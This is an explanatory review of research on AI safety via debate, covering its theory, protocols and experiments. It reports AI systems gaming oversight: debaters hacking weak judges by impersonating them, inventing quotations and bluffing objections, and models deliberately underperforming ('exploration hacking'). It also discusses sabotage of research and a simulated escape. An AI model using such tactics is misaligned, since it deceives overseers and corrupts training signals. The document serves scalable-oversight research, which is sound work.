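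Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge directly. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and the bigger the error, the more she gains. She also gets a reward at the start that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. In each round, Bob's new estimates are checked for consistency with his earlier ones.

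In the example with $N$, Bob can say that Alice's answer is certainly false, that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, and that each is 90% likely to be true. Suppose that a judge could settle the subclaims at this point. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

$$0.9\times 0.1 - 0.1\times 0.9 = 0$$

She can make a profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't.

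The main theorem has two halves. Let $d$ be the number of levels in the argument, and let $\rho$ measure how sensitive each conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has an argument with sensitivity at most $\rho$, then her expected payoff is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average payoff to at most

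$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as the developers like if Bob does enough extra work. An Alice who often lies therefore earns less than an honest one, and developers can tell from her average payoff whether training has worked. The guarantee is about averages, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong.

Under the sensitivity condition, which the paper calls stability, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If an argument has ten steps and fails if any step fails, $\rho$ is 10.

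A low $\rho$ greatly reduces the number of debates needed for training. With four subclaims at each of ten levels, an opponent who challenges at random would need about a million debates to find a single flaw once. With $\rho=2$, the new protocol needs about a thousand debates before it gives a useful signal. But Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, by a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims, so each step of the argument must have only a few.

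If Alice knows the truth but has only a delicate argument for it, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated lie, and because they think people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many vague judgements. Mathematical proofs are often delicate, so they suggest leaving those to proof-checking software. The July 2026 revision of their paper corrects a mistake in the first definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

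### Mistakes that help the liar

All of these protocols end with a human judgement. Suppose the judge in the prime example is right about every number from 1 to 100 except 91, which the judge thinks is prime. Alice can claim 26 primes and always count 91 as the extra one. Even if Bob challenges correctly at every step, the judge will confirm that 91 is prime and wrongly declare Alice the winner every time.

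Human judges often make predictable mistakes, which a debater can exploit more easily than random ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained judges are swayed by the first figure they hear and make errors in statistical reasoning, and that pointing out a flaw is useless if the judge doesn't recognise it as one.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) studied this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. They show that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argue that a diverse jury could reduce the risk, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. If one juror wrongly thinks 91 is prime, another 87 and a third 57, a majority vote is still right about all three numbers. As with votes among copies of Hugh, this fails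 if all three jurors make the same mistake. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that judges are reliable even in the worst case, on whatever claims a debater can steer them towards.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes accounting for the judge's mistakes by letting one debater, Bob, overrule the judge on a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, his opponent, Alice, can win only with an argument that would survive any set of mistakes of that size. Suppose Bob can overrule one answer in a hundred. Alice can't win by correctly claiming that there are exactly 25 primes up to 100, because Bob can change the verdict on 97. She can win by claiming that there are at least 20, because changing one verdict still leaves 24.

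It is hard to say which questions the judge's error rate, $\varepsilon$, should be measured on. The judge is wrong about 1% of the numbers up to 100, but about 100% of the numbers that Alice brings up once she has learned to use 91. UK AISI acknowledges that trained debaters could steer towards very strange questions, for which a judge's record on ordinary questions is a poor guide. A commenter also asked how to measure $\varepsilon$ for questions without known answers. One reply was to have teams of experts spend much longer on some of them. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, which bases the figure on how much error debate can tolerate without measuring how often people are wrong.

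### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate the fewest bits (zeros or ones) that a judge must read from the question and the debate to decide correctly. They call this number debate query complexity.

To keep it low, Alice records the result of every step of a computation, and Bob gives the location of a step she got wrong. The judge reads the location, then Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation with $s$ steps this takes at most

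$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or about 43 for a trillion steps. The main theorem is that debate can settle every problem it can efficiently decide at all with a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

The paper's figure of around 20 bits for a question a million bits long is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit, and the theorem allows some multiple of it. A bit is also much less than a human judgement, which can take anywhere from a moment, to check one logical step, to perhaps an hour, to decide whether a study has a serious flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues again assume unlimited debaters, and leave limited ones and questions of human value as open problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts human judgements directly and looks for protocols that need few of them.

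### Whether training reaches good play

The theorems describe what happens when the debaters play well, but developers have to train them to do so. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this. The prover-estimator results also require Bob to have more computing power than Alice and to keep adapting to whatever strategy she has settled on.

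A capable model might also deliberately debate badly. For example, it might never try a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it, so training would never reinforce that argument. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One possible test is to hold one debater, Alice, fixed and keep training the other, Bob, against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't holding much back. The test needs a new training method that gets Bob to try the arguments he had been avoiding.

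Debate training can be useful without being perfect. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that models trained through debate on mathematics problems exploited an AI judge less than a single model trained directly on that judge's rewards.

### What else a developer would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

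1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause a disaster.

The theory of debate mainly supports the second claim, and only if the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments and people's judgements are good enough on the questions that reach them. The first claim requires evidence that the models aren't exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get it. For the third claim, they would keep training the system with debate while the company uses it, because new questions may differ from the old ones. The 2018 proposal, by contrast, let developers stop using debate once training was over.

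The fourth claim depends on where the system runs. In the paper's example, one copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. A few bad papers would do limited harm, but the argument doesn't extend to systems that can take irreversible actions.

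In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case along these lines. They restricted their example to conceptual and factual questions about AI research, where they expected people to have fewer systematic biases, and left out questions that involve value judgements. Their argument would cover a debate about whether an experiment's results are real, but not one about how much a city should pay for more reliable trains.

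## Experiments with consultation and debate

Debate can help a judge find the right answer and still be a poor way to train AI systems. Training rewards debaters for winning, so it may teach them to exploit the judge's errors instead of being right. Researchers call this judge hacking. Most experiments since 2022 have measured how well people or AI models judge debates whose participants were not trained to debate. Only a few have trained the debaters and checked how this changed their answers.

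### Debaters who can read what the judge can't

Early experiments used multiple-choice questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for the answers in one or two rounds, which did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to a summary by Google DeepMind. A year later, Michael and colleagues tested both debate and consultancy, with the story hidden from the judge. Debate helped when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

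Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued over three rounds for opposing answers to a question about it. The judge saw their arguments and the verified quotations from the story, but not the story itself. For comparison, some judges questioned a single consultant, and others saw only the question and the two answers.

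| What the judge had | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by sampling up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a second model rated most likely to convince the judge. This made AI judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but less accurate in consultations.

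Much of debate's benefit here may come from hiding the story from the judge. A judge who hasn't read it mainly needs someone to find the right passage, and each debater has a reason to quote whatever the other leaves out. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested weaker AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. When the debaters had no hidden text, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

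### What 507 people decided

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a test with human judges in which the debaters had no text hidden from the judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again. Some participants also discussed the debate in groups. The researchers collected 507 human judgements.

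| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Starting accuracy was low because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably reject the true statement that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for them. If people with the true belief pick the right statement 75% of the time and people with the false belief 25% of the time, the starting accuracy is 50%, however common the false belief is among the public. This balance let the researchers test whether debate corrected mistaken judges or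 misled well-informed ones, and they found that it corrected far more false beliefs than it introduced.

Accuracy in the debate condition rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised it to 50%, so only the last 7.6 points are better than guessing. The percentages imply about 92 participants in this condition. The rise is statistically significant, but with so few people the final accuracy isn't clearly distinguishable from chance. The consultancy group also happened to start ten points higher, so the gap between the two groups' changes in accuracy is larger than the nine-point gap between their final scores.

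Consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate. After a debate, confidence was a better indicator of accuracy. The about 28% of judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same pool.

Voting produced the highest accuracy, but the researchers got these figures by grouping judgements they had already collected, not by running a new experiment. Part of the larger gain is also arithmetic. If three independent judges are each right with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability

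$$3p^2-2p^3$$

At $p=0.45$ this is 43%, and at $p=0.6$ it is 65%. Voting therefore exaggerates any change that crosses 50%. The 65.3% is still encouraging as a final score. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the groups that talked after reading the debate.

### AI judges and AI juries

AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this fall could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from their training data, so debate could add little.

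To imitate people's mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false view of each topic. Debate corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro the most. When assigned a false view, it chose the right statement 3.5% of the time before the debate and 20.2% afterwards. Judges may have kept their false views partly because they were instructed to answer from the assigned viewpoint, though they were also told to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

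Larger AI juries were not reliably better. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly outperform three, and requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-judge panels of identical models, outvoted judges gave up correct answers more often (25.8% of the time) than wrong ones (17.7%). But discussion improved accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personalities.

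The researchers assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, so the results apply to typical claims. A trained debater could instead look for the claims that a jury is most likely to misjudge. No domain experts had checked the statements.

### A critic as a source of reward labels

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps weak AI judges give more accurate labels to use as rewards. The judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer defended its own answer, as in open consultancy.

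In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, the judge's score rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. This kind of improvement is useful for training because rewarding wrong answers reinforces bad reasoning.

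A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. The judge gave the same verdict with and without later rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. Adding a second consultant on the programming tasks did not close the gap, so the gain didn't come simply from giving the judge more text. The size of the gain depended on the judge's instructions. For one pair of models, a simpler prompt reduced it from 14 points to 7.

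In the two pairs where debate failed, the judge clearly relied on the critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, one of these judges did its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added a mathematics task and described the pattern as a capability threshold that the weak judge has to exceed. The original study had only five pairs, so it is hard to separate the effect of the models' general capability from that of the critic's advantage over the judge.

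### Judges further behind the debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the capability gap between overseer and AI widens. They used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and took each model's general rating from votes on Chatbot Arena. A model rated 400 points above another would win about ten comparisons in eleven. They then measured how well models with different general ratings performed as overseers and as opponents in four games.

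In debates about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better. Stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge, probably because their opponents were stronger too. In the game about code, the models that planted hidden flaws improved faster than the models that looked for them as general ability increased. The stronger planting models produced working flaws more often, but those flaws were no harder to detect.

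Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Three steps that each work 90% of the time all work only 73% of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
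| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the liar | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for debate is much higher than the results for the other games but hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random players in the other games would almost never win. The calculation also extrapolates from trends in models that the researchers had only prompted to compete, and training could make debaters much better at exploiting a judge.

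### When training rewards the winner

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters against copies of themselves raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants brought no such gain. The task was to answer questions about stories. Because the researchers assigned each debater its answer, the result doesn't show whether training makes a model give better answers of its own.

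In August 2026, Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder, so if six votes went to Alice, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. Training in both roles updated the same model.

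In the comparison without debate, Alice wrote a solution and the judge assessed it alone. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the true answer. The debate training never used the true answers, but the researchers used them to measure accuracy.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, while the judge's reward kept rising. The judge also got steadily worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient. With a critic, this coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without true answers can't tell when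 accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful to them than two extra points of accuracy.

Without a critic, Alice learned to write commentary in which it pretended to be the judge or Bob. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by the time training was 30% complete. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Over the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A developer could filter out the impersonation, but that might not be enough. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning easily exploits AI judges of mathematics, and the solutions that fooled those judges were ordinary wrong ones.

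The two-point difference in peak accuracy is based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers estimated a 99.9% chance that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate used without a critic, and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. Slower training could explain part of the delay in judge hacking, but wouldn't by itself explain a higher peak.

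The benefit of further argument depended on the judge. A rebuttal from Alice made no difference with the standard judge, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, adding a critic helped, and adding a critic followed by a rebuttal helped more.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions, as human raters often do in RLHF, led to faster judge hacking because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice number the steps of its solution lowered peak accuracy, and the hacking eventually became worse.

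### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her reward no longer depends on whether her answer is right, so she can't learn anything useful from it.

The researchers therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and all three limits worked. But a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle mistake, so the limit could let some wrong answers through.

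Bob still bluffed within the limit. It used bold type and complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. The standard instructions told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Bob often confirmed them at first, but rarely by the end of training, because it was rewarded for saying that Alice was wrong.

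In a Google DeepMind post about the work, the researchers say that Bob's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because the finished system keeps only Alice's first answer and Bob is there to find as many flaws in it as possible. This defence is reasonable as long as the judge can ignore Bob's false claims. But the researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

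The experiments also tested whether a critic, Bob, could learn to help the judge assess Alice's answers. Bob learned to classify the answers reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. A critic can therefore identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts are noisy or hard to change.

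Google DeepMind compares these results with work from the same year by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy also rose in that work, but judge hacking got worse, as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Google DeepMind points to differences in the set-up. Wells and colleagues used a smaller model and easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training. The judge was also already good at assessing the answers. Google DeepMind thinks this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. In Google DeepMind's own experiment, the model still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions, and training adjusted all of its weights.

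These differences may matter, because a critic with few real errors to find may be more likely to invent some, but neither study varied them one at a time. The results are also more similar than they first appear, since Google DeepMind's critic behaved much the same way when its critiques had no length limit.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Training a critic is expensive and gives it a reason to bluff, so it would be convenient if an untrained one were enough. The research group Arcadia Alignment investigated this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. Selecting the highest-scoring solutions imitates training the proposer, and selecting the most damaging critiques imitates training the critic. If $H(a,c)$ is the judge's score for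 solution $a$ after critique $c$, strong selection on both sides approaches

$$\arg\max_a\,\min_c\,H(a,c)$$

which is the solution that best survives its most damaging critique.

When the group selected solutions on the judge's score alone, accuracy on programming problems fell as the proposer's win rate rose. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect and raised accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference on average. Rebuttals helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

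Google DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, think the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, because in their early experiments training against a fixed critic was no better than training with the judge alone. The amount of optimisation may explain the disagreement. Arcadia Alignment selected the best of at most 20 solutions, whereas reinforcement learning makes a long series of updates and can discover tricks that work on every question. A fixed critic might be adequate for selecting among a few solutions but fail once the proposer has learned how to get past it. Arcadia Alignment's main results also cover only 28 questions, and it acknowledges that its method could miss a small benefit from a better critic.

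### Human judges and questions without an answer key

None of these experiments trained debaters against human judges. Khan and colleagues came closest, but they used an AI model's predictions to select arguments and then showed those arguments to people. Capital letters may impress people less than they impress a small AI judge, but people have other weaknesses that debaters could learn to exploit in training. Google DeepMind notes that its judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so a person overseeing a far more capable AI could fail in ways the experiment would not reveal.

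The researchers expect AI models to judge most training debates, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. People would design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. Under this plan, Carro and colleagues' findings on AI judges, which are less encouraging than their findings on people, become just as important. Fidelity to a person's considered judgement would also depend on how well the audits detect errors that the AI judge and the debaters share.

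Mathematics is a favourable test because a final answer is either right or wrong. It also makes judging harder in one respect, because bad reasoning sometimes ends in the right answer. A judge who notices a bad step may still have to solve the problem to know whether Alice should win. Google DeepMind expects persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on questions with no fixed answer, such as the quality of a research plan or the fairness of a policy.

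Judge hacking may also generalise more easily than mathematical skill. When Google DeepMind trained on a fifth of the problems, gains in convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than gains from learning correct mathematics. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model tricks that it then uses on every question.

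For tasks without known answers, Google DeepMind proposes measuring accuracy with a more powerful AI judge that is kept out of training. Like Gao and colleagues' gold model, this judge could reveal when debaters exploit the weaker judge used for training, but not mistakes that both judges share.
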